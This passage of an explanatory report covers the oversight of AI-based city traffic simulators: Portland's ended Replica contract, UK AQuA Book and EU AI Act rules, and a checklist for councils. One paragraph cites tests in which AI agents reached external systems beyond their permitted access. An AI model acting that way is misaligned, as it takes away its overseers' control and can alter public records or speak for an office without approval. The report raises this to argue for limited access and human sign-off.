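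Accounts differ on what ended the contract. Govlaunch, a directory of local-government projects, blames a disagreement over data sharing. Metro asked for the raw data from which Replica built its synthetic residents, and Replica saw this as a threat to phone users' privacy. Silicon Florist's *Portland kicks Sidewalk Labs Replica to the curb* (2021) quotes the reporter Kate Kaye, who obtained project records through freedom of information requests. She found disputes over data quality, transparency, access, privacy and equity during a year and a half of testing and customisation. News of the contract's end came out in February 2021.

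Replica's synthetic people were not language-model agents, but a city that buys a simulator built on such agents could end up in the same dispute. Metro could refuse because it had criteria to point to, and its own travel model and staff to judge the product. A small town that buys a simulator because it has no modellers would find it much harder to object if the vendor proposed easier criteria.

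The dispute also shows why a simulator is hardest to check where a city most wants it. Metro was interested in Replica partly because Metro had few counts of cyclists. That left Replica with little data to fit its model to and Metro with little to check it against. A language model would make this lack of data less visible, since it could produce thousands of cyclists, with routes and reasons for riding, even for a city with no sensors. Portland might have done better to spend part of the budget on counting bicycles first.

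Checking a simulator can also conflict with protecting privacy. The raw data might have shown Metro why the results were poor, but they would also have exposed real people's movements. An auditor whom both sides trusted could have examined the data without handing them to the government. A city can avoid most of this conflict by collecting its own counts, because a sensor that records 212 bicycles a day doesn't record who rode them.

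A vendor can publish some of this evidence. For Northern California, Replica's *Data quality report* (2021) compares the company's model with census surveys, traffic volumes, transit boardings and counts of non-motorized trips. A council can ask for the same comparison for its own area, but it should choose some of the counts itself and withhold them from the vendor until the model is finished.

### Rules that already apply

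Britain's main guidance on checking government models is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). The current edition, dated 1 July 2025 on its catalogue page, replaces the 2015 edition and adds advice on AI and other *black-box models*, whose workings are hidden or hard to understand. The term also covers proprietary software, so a closed city simulator that runs on a language model would be a black box both because it uses AI and because it is proprietary.

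The book uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that analysts must follow or explain why they didn't. Its requirements include having all analysis assured, meaning checked for fitness for its purpose, by someone independent of the person who did it. The amount of checking should match the risk. New methods need more checking, as does work that will strongly affect the public or that a decision depends on almost entirely. The simulated bus cut would need little checking if it were used as a source of ideas, and a great deal if it were the main evidence for the vote.

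The book also gives people separate roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. In the bus example, the vendor's own staff could not be the only assurers.

Analysts should also keep a log of assumptions, recording the reason for each, its likely effect, and the names of the people who made it and signed it off. This would be demanding for a simulator built on a language model, because every sentence in a persona may be an assumption. For CityReal, for example, the log would need a name beside every instruction that the search program adds. Under the book's guidance, repeated runs of a model with randomness should give the results one would expect, but they need not be identical.

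The AQuA Book is written for central government, and the related *Quality assurance maturity model*, updated in September 2025, covers departments, relevant arm's-length bodies and people who work on their behalf. A town council that buys a simulator for its own bus service can follow the AQuA Book voluntarily, as the book encourages, but the book does not require the council to do so.

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk, including safety components in the operation of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supply, and systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential benefits. Providers and users of such systems will have duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. The Act also covers companies outside the Union that sell AI systems there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026),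 so an American or Chinese simulator sold in the Union would not be exempt.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. These are the main dates as of December 2026:

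- Market surveillance authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement also depends on member states having set up those authorities.
- New bans took effect on 2 December 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, they concern sexual images, so they have little to do with planning.
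- The duties for uses listed in Annex III begin on 2 December 2027.
- The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, begin on 2 August 2028.

A planning simulator would probably not be high-risk under the Act, because a forecast of how many people a bus cut would strand does not operate infrastructure or decide anything about an identified person. The boundary is not completely settled, since Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act's approach still leaves an odd gap, because it would treat a system that wrongly refuses one resident a benefit as high-risk, but not a simulator whose wrong forecast leaves 60 residents without a bus home. The city would still have to help its staff understand AI, because that duty applies whatever the level of risk.

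This is roughly how the two sets of rules would treat the number 9 bus:

| Use | AQuA Book, for a UK department | EU AI Act, for a city in the Union |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | A light check by someone other than the analyst | Staff need some understanding of AI |
| Informing the vote | Independent checks, logged assumptions and a statement of uncertainty | As above |
| Justifying a cut already made | As for informing the vote, and a log that shows when and why the council decided | As above |
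| Cancelling buses automatically | The most thorough checks, repeated as the system changes | Probably as above, but software that controlled traffic signals could be high-risk from December 2027 |

Neither set of rules would apply to Portland. A contract is therefore the main protection for many cities, and Metro's acceptance criteria protected Portland more than any regulation listed here would have.

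### Advice for planners

In their *Nature Cities* review of generative AI, Zhang and colleagues address questions that the UGI preprint left out, although Fengli Xu and Yong Li worked on both papers. They ask cities to validate these tools in the context where they will be used. According to Northeastern Global News, the team examined more than 100 studies and proposed an ethical framework with five themes: fairness, privacy, explainability, controllability and community participation. They warn that false or unexplained output becomes a "governance risk" in disaster response and large infrastructure projects.

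Protecting privacy can conflict with checking for fairness. A city needs data on night workers to find out whether a simulator treats them fairly, but they may be few enough to identify. In Portland, the rule that removed people with unusual travel patterns protected privacy but probably made the equity analysis worse.

Ryan Wang, another member of the team, says that AI companies and planners should share the duty of validation. But if they share it, then after a bad forecast the planner can blame the simulator, its developer can blame the language model, and the model's developer can say it never claimed the model could predict bus ridership. The AQuA Book's roles are a good remedy because they assign each part of the duty to a person. Moro adds that human review is expensive and that accepting a language model's output at face value is much cheaper. A council comparing the price of a simulator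 with that of a travel survey should therefore include the wages of the people who will check the simulator.

Gordon, Lees and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Urban Intelligences*, imagine a digital twin of Boston's Fenway neighbourhood, with AI agents, that draws on community conversation instead of sensor feeds and is designed to stay incomplete. City simulators are usually promoted for their completeness, which a language model achieves by filling gaps with whatever is typical. If a twin left a blank where nobody had described a courtyard or a street market, residents could see what was missing and add it. Such a twin would be little help in counting stranded passengers, and the people who join the conversation might be those who already attend meetings. It seems best suited to exploring ideas, where a visible gap does no harm.

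Once a simulator can act, general advice to planners on AI agents also applies to it. In Planetizen's *When AI goes rogue*, from October 2026, the columnist Tom Sanchez draws lessons from tests in which AI companies' agents reached external systems they were not supposed to touch. He blames a combination of a goal, access that nobody knew the agent had and too little oversight. In a planning office, he expects the result to be an email sent by mistake, a changed permit record or an unapproved public statement. The obvious precaution is to give an agent only the access it needs and have a person approve anything that leaves the office. A simulator needs to read a copy of the city's map, but there is rarely a reason to let it write to the city's live records.

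Sanchez also cites research by PayIt, a company that sells payment software to governments. Nearly 90 per cent of respondents said that local governments should always disclose their use of AI, and only 32 per cent would let an AI agent handle government services for them. Residents are unlikely to be forgiving if they learn afterwards that simulated neighbours were used to represent them at a planning meeting.

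### What a council should ask to see

- A statement, written before the first run, of the decision that the simulation will inform and the result that would change the council's mind.
- Acceptance criteria agreed before the purchase, and the simulator's errors on local counts that the vendor had not seen.
- The same errors for small groups, such as night workers and wheelchair users, or an admission that nobody has the data to measure them.
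- Forecasts from a cheaper method, such as a passenger survey or a conventional model.
- The results of every run, including the ones that the office chose not to present.
- A list of the data sources, with what the people in them agreed to.
- A record of what real residents said, kept apart from anything that simulated residents said.
- A list of the live systems that the software can change, and the name of the person who can switch it off.
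- The names of the people who built, checked and approved the analysis, and of the official who will answer questions about it in public.
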